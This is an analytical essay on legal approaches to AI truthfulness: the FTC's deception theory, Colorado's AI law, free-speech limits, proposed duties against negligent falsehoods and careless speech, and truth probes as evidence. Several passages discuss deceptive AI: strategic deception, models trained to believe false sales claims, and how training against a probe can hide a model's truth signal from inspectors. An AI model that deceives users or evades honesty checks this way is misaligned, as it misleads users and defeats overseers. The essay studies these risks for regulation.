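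If "truthful outputs" in Executive Order 14365 means whatever a model would produce without interference, these objections refute that idea of truthfulness. They are weaker against the FTC's own wording. According to ZwillGen, a company fails the FTC's test if it chose to "intentionally produce a worse output" to serve some other aim. That test compares two systems the company could have built, and neither has to be natural or neutral.

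### Proof from a company's own records

The FTC could therefore use evidence of intent to answer the objection that a language model has no neutral baseline. A diesel engine has no neutral setting either, since engineers choose how it burns fuel. The FTC didn't have to define a neutral engine to sue Volkswagen for deception in 2016, after the company advertised "clean diesel" cars whose software reduced emissions mainly when it detected a laboratory test.

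Suppose an AI company tests two versions of a model on the same history questions. One gets 92 per cent right and the other 85 per cent. A manager writes that the less accurate version will cause less trouble with a certain senator, and the company releases that version as "our most accurate model yet". The company's answer key may contain mistakes, but the scores and the manager's message are enough to show which version the company thought was better, why it chose the other and that its advertisement was false.

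Such evidence would be convincing, but it would probably be hard to get in the cases the FTC seems to care about most, because the test depends on the word "worse". If a developer sincerely believes that standard histories leave out many victims of a massacre and trains its model to give a higher figure, its records will show an attempt to make the answer more accurate. The FTC's example could cover this developer, since it describes one correcting what it "believes" are injustices in the facts. To win, the FTC would have to prove that the higher figure is wrong, which requires a standard of truth from outside the company, or at least that the developer suspected it was wrong.

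Companies also make outputs worse for ordinary reasons. A shorter answer leaves out details, and a cheaper model makes more mistakes. The FTC accepts that systems balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and other objectives, and it would presumably excuse the cheaper model under its phrase about resource constraints. A company could then lower accuracy without telling anyone if it did so to save money, but not if it did so to avoid offending people. This distinction may match what consumers expect, but the FTC would need evidence that it does.

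The exemption for hallucinations is also unclear. The attorneys general warn that hallucinations may come to depend on developers' design choices as the technology improves, and to some extent they already do. Kalai and colleagues tried a check in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The check removes many wrong answers but also some right ones. A developer that leaves it out to score higher on an accuracy ranking has decided to accept more false answers for the sake of another objective. The FTC's wording would allow it to call this either a technological limitation or a design decision.

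Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) ask how the FTC would distinguish a model's mistake from manipulation, and whether a company could avoid enforcement by calling a slanted answer a hallucination. Company records would help in the clearest cases. But a slant can also come from thousands of small judgments by raters who didn't mean to distort anything, and there may be no record that explains it.

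### Colorado and the claim about state law

Colorado's AI law is the only state law the FTC discusses at length. The original Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discriminatory results from AI systems. The FTC argues that this could push a company to suppress a correct output because it would affect one group more than another.

Avoiding unequal results can reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 from the first group and 40 from the second would repay. A program that predicted this perfectly would approve those 100 people and be right about all 200 applicants. If a law required equal approval rates and the lender approved 50 from each group, it would have to refuse ten people from the first group who would have repaid and accept ten from the second who would not. The program would then be right about 180 applicants,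 or 90 per cent.

Reducing bias can also increase accuracy. ZwillGen gives the example of facial recognition. Early systems learned mostly from pictures of white men and did worse on everyone else, and developers fixed this largely by training on more varied pictures. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center says that removing bias makes systems more accurate. That holds for facial recognition but not for the loan example, so a law's effect on accuracy depends on what the law requires.

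Colorado replaced its act in May 2026. According to the three digital-rights groups, the new version applies from January 2027 to automated systems that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. When someone sues over discrimination that state law already forbids, the act divides the fault between the developer and the business. As the groups describe it, the act does not require equal approval rates. A cautious company could still adjust its results for fear of being sued, which is what worries the FTC. Inserra and colleagues share this concern and expect the act to make companies retrain their models, add caveats or withhold lawful answers.

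Even if the FTC is right about the pressure, its argument against state law is incomplete. Federal law overrides a conflicting state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. But the FTC says that clear disclosure can prevent deception. A company that sells credit-scoring software could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its scores to satisfy Colorado and telling its customers that it does so. Obeying both would be impossible only if a state required the adjustment and banned or prevented the disclosure. The digital-rights groups note that the FTC hasn't identified any state law that requires deception.

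The FTC could still argue that such laws obstruct the purpose of the ban on deception. A court would have to decide whether they do, because a policy statement can't override a state law. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The digital-rights groups cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the agency that issued it had relied on a policy statement instead of a power granted by Congress. They add that Executive Order 14365 separately calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could do it alone.

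### The objection from free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The leading opinion warned that upholding the law would let the government "compile a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable".

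Critics with quite different politics cite *Alvarez* against the FTC. The digital-rights groups compare the proposal to a hypothetical policy in which an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Hardly anyone would call such a policy consumer protection. Inserra and colleagues ask whether the FTC could have prosecuted Fox News over its old slogan, "Fair & Balanced".

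The critics also object that the proposal is politically one-sided. Its examples of distortion are correcting historical injustices and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", and it grew out of an order that lists ideas the administration dislikes. The digital-rights groups warn that a later commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The Washington Legal Foundation worries that a commission could penalize outputs that praise free markets. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, so a company might change its model to avoid one.

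The newspaper comparison works only if a model's outputs are somebody's protected speech. The digital-rights groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to display as expression. They argue that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and writes instructions. But in the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm that only shows users what it predicts they will like may deserve less protection. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the audience has its own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Developers who argue that a model's answers express their own judgment may also find it harder to claim in a defamation case, as Google did in Munich, that they only pass on what others have written.

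The FTC's best reply is that it would be regulating advertising, not the models' answers. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), commercial speech is protected only if it isn't misleading. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* also allowed for laws against lies told to obtain money. The FTC has already acted against AI companies over their advertising. Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, and the FTC alleged that it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. The digital-rights groups approve of such cases because each concerns a claim about what a product can do.

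This answer is sound for specific claims but much weaker for a promise that the FTC has to infer. Inserra and colleagues list some of the marketing the FTC relies on, including OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more useful and reliable, and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". These are different promises, and nobody could measure whether a company has kept either of them.

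Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC has read a single promise into many companies' varied advertisements. He cites a case about the calcium in Kraft's cheese slices. Under that precedent, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understood an advertisement unless the implied claim is reasonably clear on its face. The figure of 90 per cent isn't such evidence, because it indicates how seldom people check answers, not what they think the developer was aiming for. A survey could provide that evidence by asking users of each product what they believe its answers are designed to do and whether a particular hidden aim would change their minds about using it.

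### What a company would have to disclose

If the FTC won a case, the remedy could raise the constitutional problem again. The FTC could order the company to stop making the false claim, as it would with any other product. The digital-rights groups argue that the proposal goes further and makes a company either build the model that the FTC thinks it advertised or publish a disclaimer that satisfies the FTC. The government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

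Disclaimers might not inform anyone either. California requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that can cause cancer. Many businesses post the warning just to be safe, so it is now so common that most Californians ignore it. The Washington Legal Foundation expects AI companies to add disclaimers for the same reason, until every chatbot carries a notice that it may have a hidden agenda.

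The digital-rights groups would prefer companies to publish information that already exists, such as the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation. Executive Order 14319 already accepts sharing the system prompt as one way for suppliers to be open about ideological judgments. A prompt telling the model to avoid a subject would be good evidence of output steering, and a company can publish it without having to admit to anything. But the FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort facts. The effects of that training would be spread through the weights, and the published prompt could show no sign of them.

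## Proposals for a legal duty of truthfulness, and what each rule needs to know about the model

A company that clearly disclosed its chatbot's other aims would satisfy the FTC, no matter how often the chatbot was wrong. Some researchers would go further and impose a legal duty on providers for the answers themselves. They disagree about what the duty should cover and who should judge whether a provider has met it.

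### Why regulate truthfulness and not honesty

Evans and colleagues proposed a legal duty of truthfulness in 2021. They worried less about random errors than about lies, which they define as falsehoods selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, whether or not the speaker has any intentions. For example, if a company trains a sales assistant by rewarding it for every hat it sells, and customers buy more hats when it exaggerates, training will make it exaggerate, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

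A law could try to prevent such lies by requiring a system to state only what it believes, but Evans and colleagues think developers could evade this rule too easily. A developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. If training rewards a false sales claim and punishes dishonesty, a system can also satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the claim, and a developer might arrange this on purpose. The assistant would then pass every honesty check while misleading customers. Large systems may also resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false, so that no single part of the system has been dishonest. An inspector who checks whether the claim is true avoids these problems, because she only needs facts about the product.

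Jones and Bergen (2024) describe a problem with this approach in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. If any output that creates a false belief counts as deception, a random error falls into the same category as a falsehood that a system produces only when it is advantageous. They call it "strategic deception" when a system gives true answers under some instructions or rewards and false ones under others. A tester can look for this pattern by varying the instructions and comparing the answers, without deciding whether the system believes anything.

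### Negligent falsehoods

No system could avoid every false statement and still be useful, so Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time.

Evans and colleagues refer to likelihood because the people judging the statement may not know the truth either. The acceptable risk of error depends on the subject and on how confidently the system speaks. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so an assistant could be at fault for flatly asserting either view, but not for giving a view and mentioning the disagreement. They would even let an assistant say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees.

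It is harder to decide what a system could feasibly have recognised. The proposal would take into account any information the system could easily have looked up and any that its developer should have given it. It would not excuse a system for being less capable than its rivals, since companies could then escape liability by releasing systems that seem weak. Instead, it would compare the statement with what other systems say in the same situation. Suppose an AI sales assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other AI sales assistants would describe the hat more accurately or admit that they don't know.

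This comparison fails if one company dominates the market or if every sales assistant has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest another method, in which human evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and a group of benchmark AI systems learns to predict such scores. If *a* is the evaluators' score, *b* is the benchmark systems' score and *t* is a threshold, a statement is negligent when

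$$a < t \quad\text{and}\quad b < t$$

Suppose *t* is 0.2. The evaluators give the claim about the hat 0.10 and the benchmark systems give it 0.15, so it is negligent. Now suppose an assistant said that a drug was safe, and a trial published a year later showed that it wasn't. The evaluators, who have read the trial, give that statement 0.05, but benchmark systems working from the earlier evidence give it 0.70, so the assistant was wrong but not negligent. As benchmark systems improve, the standard becomes stricter without any change to the law.

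Benchmark systems learn from much the same web pages as the systems they evaluate. If all of them repeat a popular misconception, the benchmark systems will give it a high score and nobody will be negligent for stating it. The method is better at detecting a system that is worse than its peers than at detecting errors that all the systems share.

Neither comparison requires access to a model's activations, but activations become relevant when someone asks what information a particular system had. The provider can check its log to see whether the hat's specification sheet was in the prompt. But if the sheet was one page in a training set of trillions of tokens, the provider can't tell from the log whether the model retained any of it. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can sometimes identify a correct answer that the model never gives. A claimant could argue that such a model had the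 information, and the provider could reply that no prompt would have elicited it. That reply seems reasonable unless the provider could have used a probe to choose the answer. A court can then judge whether a careful company would have done so, without deciding whether the model had the information.

### Certifiers, adjudicators and the danger of capture

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of body that could apply the standard. A certifier would test a system before its release, and an adjudicator would rule on complaints about particular statements afterwards. Either could be a government agency, an industry body or something decentralised like Wikipedia. They also suggest independent testers, similar to consumer organisations, who would try to get released systems to state falsehoods and would publish the results.

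A certifier needs a large test to find rare errors. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one answer out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has a 37 per cent chance of finding none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With 3,000 questions, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The questions must also resemble those of real users, and the company must release the same system that it submitted. An adjudicator avoids unrealistic tests by working with real conversations, but somebody has to keep records of them, and users may not want that.

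Either body would have the power to declare statements false, and Evans and colleagues take seriously the comparison with the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, who would find its critics' claims false. Later judges might cite those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the earlier judges had certified as truthful, so the bias could outlast the government that introduced it. Honest evaluators can also be too slow to accept a new finding. In mid-2020, a public-health agency might have wanted its assistant to say that COVID-19 was airborne, a claim much harder to verify than a car's fuel consumption.

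Their main safeguard is to let systems express almost any view with a suitable caveat. For example, an assistant could make a statement after saying that the adjudicator would probably consider it false. They would treat a rule that forbids an opinion, whatever the caveat, as a warning sign. They also want adjudicators to base rulings on evidence rather than precedent. They suggest several adjudicating bodies, so that no single one controls what counts as true, but admit that this gives political groups more bodies to try to capture.

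The caveats could become a loophole, because a provider could add one to every sentence. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and to prefer systems that give definite answers. That may be true of users choosing between products, but fear of liability encourages providers to add caveats, as it encouraged businesses to add cancer warnings in California. An adjudicator could reduce the problem by ignoring caveats that a system attaches to everything, since they don't help anyone tell doubtful answers from reliable ones.

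### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry most about errors that only an expert would notice. They call output with such errors careless speech. An answer to a factual question falls into this category if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it contains an error, relies on a single school of thought, leaves out vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty where one is due, or lacks, invents or misreports sources. An answer about a cold remedy that doesn't mention the sugar pills would therefore be careless even though every sentence in it is true.

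These researchers, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguish careless speech from Frankfurt's bullshit because developers train their models to be accurate, though only as one aim among several. In one of their examples, Microsoft's Bing chatbot explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. It cited a newspaper article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump and had apparently confused the two men.

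The harm from any one of these answers is usually small, but Wachter and colleagues think it accumulates. They compare it to the Scots-language Wikipedia, where an American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of the articles by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary. Few people read the articles closely, so the mistakes survived, and readers got the impression that Scots is just English with an odd accent. A person using a language model could make equally bad contributions that look much more expert, and developers would then train new models on them.

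Wachter and colleagues found only partial duties in European law that would cover this harm. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements unless they infringe somebody's rights. Advertisers, researchers and public archives have duties of accuracy, but a company that offers a general chatbot is none of these. The Digital Services Act's duties on misinformation apply to very large platforms that host other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates its own. The revised product liability rules, which the EU has since adopted, compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for coming to believe something false. A proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have required claimants to prove that a provider's fault led to the output and that the output caused damage.

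They found the most promising precedent in a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", although he had no connection with either. The judges knew that the suggestions came from other users' searches, not from any check of the facts, but still held that users expect a suggestion to have something to do with the person. Google didn't have to screen suggestions in advance, but once it knew of a violation it had to prevent similar ones. The Munich ruling on AI Overviews has since gone further by treating the text as Google's own statement. Both decisions protect reputation, however, so neither would help a student who got a subtly wrong account of the Thirty Years War.

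Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty for providers of both general and specialised models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to bring outputs closer to established facts, draw on a wide range of sources, and report publicly on how they do this. On especially contentious topics, they would have to consult the people affected. The public would also take part in decisions about retraining and about what a model may not say, because no company or government should be the sole arbiter of truth. This proposal draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle claims to truth through a discussion in which everyone can raise objections and nobody is coerced.

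An open process of this kind is well suited to deciding which views an answer about the death penalty should include, but much less suited to deciding whether a doctor has a licence, because the medical register settles that. Wachter and colleagues object that language models turn truth into a matter of frequency and majority opinion. A public consultation could do the same unless participants have to give evidence for their claims.

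Enforcement would be difficult too. Wachter and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is careless, and a regulator could hardly fine a company for failing to mention one more school of thought. The duty to report and a duty to signal uncertainty would be easier to enforce. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues have since shown in experiments that some models' decisions to abstain follow a measurable level of confidence. This makes a duty to signal uncertainty more practical, because a provider can no longer say that there is no confidence to report.

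### The case for sector rules

Many people who work on these problems don't want a general duty of truthfulness. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, summarise a July 2023 discussion among 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates, who generally preferred that policymakers examine specific risks in particular sectors instead of imposing broad "truthfulness obligations". A rule that dictated which sources or standards determine the truth would probably conflict with the First Amendment and with free-speech protections elsewhere. One participant recalled that people had panicked about misinformation from Wikipedia and Google, but the feared disaster never happened. Others replied that people may not realise they are talking to a model, and that users who know its general limits may still not know how it fails on the subject they are asking about.

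A participant also argued that companies already have commercial reasons to make their models more truthful, especially if they want to sell them to businesses. Scores on SimpleQA Verified have since risen sharply without any general duty of truthfulness, which partly supports this argument. But a customer's interests can differ from those of the person an answer is about. The doctor in Aachen was not paying Google, and Google acted on his complaint only after a court ordered it to.

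One advantage of sector rules is that many sectors already have an authority on the facts. A medicine has an approved label, and a company has audited accounts. But a general assistant doesn't belong to any sector. Wachter and colleagues give the example of medical advice, where some rules cover websites and others cover doctors. A medical chatbot collects information from many sources, as a website does, but gives personal advice like a doctor. One compromise would be to apply a duty according to the subject of the answer. For example, any assistant that stated the dose of a medicine would have to match the label, but its account of the Thirty Years War would remain unregulated. This would avoid a general arbiter of truth, but it would leave out most of the subtle errors that concern Wachter and colleagues.

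### One false answer under six rules

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether Dr Ruth Adler, a surgeon, is still practising. The assistant replies that the medical board suspended her in March. The board has not suspended her, and its public register lists her as licensed. The assistant had searched the web and opened a news report about Dr Rachel Adler, whom the board had suspended.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Who supplies the standard of truth | Evidence from inside the model |
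|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement about her reached someone else; for damages in the US, also fault | A court | Irrelevant to falsity, occasionally useful on fault |
| Data accuracy | The statement is about her and wrong, and the provider did not take reasonable steps to correct it | A data-protection authority, then the courts | Irrelevant to the output, needed to show that the weights hold the error |
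| Consumer deception | The provider misled users about its product in a way that matters to them | The provider's promises, as reasonable users understand them | Usually irrelevant, useful if the provider trained in a hidden distortion |
| Declared accuracy metric | The system performs below the declared level, or that level is too low for its purpose | The provider's chosen test, within official standards | Irrelevant |
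| Negligent falsehood | The statement was unacceptably likely to be false, and an AI system could have recognised this | An adjudicator, with other systems for comparison | Useful for finding out what the model had retained |
| Duty to report confidence or abstain | The assistant sounded surer than its measured confidence or its record justified | A regulator's threshold and answer key | Useful, and needed only if the law defines confidence by an internal measure |

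In a defamation case, the register shows that the statement is false. A German court could grant Dr Adler an injunction without considering fault. If she sought damages in the United States, she would need evidence about the company, such as a log showing that the assistant had opened a report about someone else, or a complaint the company had ignored.

Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, she could demand that the provider correct the output. If the assistant stops mentioning a suspension when the search tool is off, the error probably came from the search, and retraining the model wouldn't fix it. If the assistant still mentions it, the model's activations could help locate a false association in the weights.

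The rule on consumer deception would help her very little. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and the person the provider may have misled is the patient. The FTC would also treat an accidental confusion of two surgeons as a hallucination, which its theory exempts.

Article 15 of the AI Act wouldn't apply to an ordinary assistant, but it would eventually apply to a hospital's tool for screening job applicants. Suppose the provider of such a tool declares that 95 per cent of its statements about applicants are correct. One false statement about Dr Adler wouldn't contradict that figure. A regulator who checked 1,000 statements would expect about 50 errors, and the count would typically vary by about 7 in either direction by chance. Seventy errors would be strong evidence that the declared figure is too high. If the regulator found 48, the provider would have met its declared level, even if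 Dr Adler had lost a job because of the false statement.

An adjudicator could test for a negligent falsehood by giving five other assistants the same question and news report. If four of them distinguish the two surgeons by first name, the original answer was negligent. If all five make the same error, it may not have been, although the harm to Dr Adler is the same.

To enforce a duty to report confidence, a regulator needs to know how often the assistant would repeat the claim. If the assistant says "suspended" in seven attempts out of ten and "still practising" in the other three, the regulator could fault it for answering without expressing doubt. But an assistant that reads the wrong report every time may say "suspended" in all ten, and the duty would not catch the error. A regulator who instead required stated confidence to match the share of correct answers would need the assistant's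 results on many questions.

### Whether a probe could show what a model knew

Some claimants may still want to prove what a model "knew". Suppose Dr Adler suspects that a rival clinic, which runs the assistant on its own website, trained it to discredit competitors. A probe showing that the model represented "Dr Ruth Adler is suspended" as false while stating it would support her suspicion. Evans and colleagues imagined a lie detector of this kind, which would find mismatches between a system's statements and its beliefs, but noted that it would miss any falsehood the system believed.

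Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal courts consider how often a scientific method is wrong and whether specialists accept it when deciding whether to admit evidence based on it. Polygraphs, which are supposed to detect lies from changes in pulse and breathing, have had trouble meeting such tests. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, partly because experts disagreed about its reliability. Experts also disagree about whether truth probes detect truth, so probes would face a similar objection.

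Even a fairly accurate probe could prove little. Let *r* be the share of false answers for which the model had represented the truth. Suppose the probe raises an alarm for a share *s* of these answers, and wrongly for a share *f* of the other false answers. When it raises an alarm, the probability that the model had represented the truth is

$$\frac{r\,s}{r\,s + (1-r)\,f}$$

If *r* is 0.1, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, the probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. A civil claimant who has to show that something is more likely than not would narrowly fail if this were her only evidence. If the probe made half as many mistakes of each kind, the probability would be 68 per cent and she would succeed. A court couldn't do this calculation with real figures, because nobody knows *r* for commercial assistants and researchers have measured error rates mostly on simple statements about subjects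 such as cities and companies.

The two sides could also choose different probes. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change from layer to layer, so Dr Adler's expert might read one layer and find that the model represented the statement as false, while the clinic's expert read another and found the opposite. To prevent this, a court could require both experts to commit to the layer, the training statements and the cut-off before they see the result for the disputed sentence. They would also need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the pages it had retrieved, because the activations depend on all of these. If the clinic had deleted that version, neither expert could run the probe.

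A provider can also train a model so that a known probe stops working. Suppose a model marks statements as true or false in the first entry of its activations, and later layers use that entry. An inspector's probe reads it with *w* = (1, 0). The provider then trains the model further, adding a penalty whenever the model makes a statement that the probe scores as false. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer stating falsehoods, or by moving the mark to the second entry, where later layers can learn to find it but the inspector's probe can't. If false statements still bring in sales, training will favour moving the mark, because that avoids the penalty and keeps the sales, and this can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Evans and colleagues warned that training could reward a system for getting around an honesty check.

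In this example, an inspector with access to the weights could fit a new probe and find the mark again at *w* = (0, 1). Real models have thousands of entries and could hide the information in more complicated ways. The detectors in *Did You Lie?* did much worse on models trained to lie, which suggests that retraining a probe won't always be enough. A law could forbid providers to train against an official probe, and an investigator could check the training records. But Evans and colleagues hoped that developers would use lie detectors during training to find situations in which a system becomes dishonest. A regulator could let developers use their own probes for this and keep others secret for inspections. That would help only if training against the developers' probes left the secret ones working, and it might not, since both would rely on the same signal.

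For most claimants, tests of behaviour would be cheaper and easier to explain to a judge. Dr Adler's expert could ask the clinic's assistant about her without its usual instructions, then with them, and then about surgeons who don't compete with the clinic. If the assistant gives false answers only about competitors, its behaviour fits Jones and Bergen's description of strategic deception. If the false answers stop when the instructions are removed, the instructions are the likely cause, and the court can read them. If the false answers persist, the clinic may have trained the assistant to give them, and the clinic's training data and emails would be better evidence of its purpose than any probe.

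Probes are more useful for deciding which answers to check, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary search. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about doctors and 1 per cent are false. A probe that flags 80 per cent of the false answers and 10 per cent of the true ones would flag 8,000 false answers and 99,000 true ones. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged answers would be false, far too few for a flag to serve as evidence in court. But the provider could find 8,000 of the 10,000 errors by checking 107,000 answers against the medical register instead of a million.
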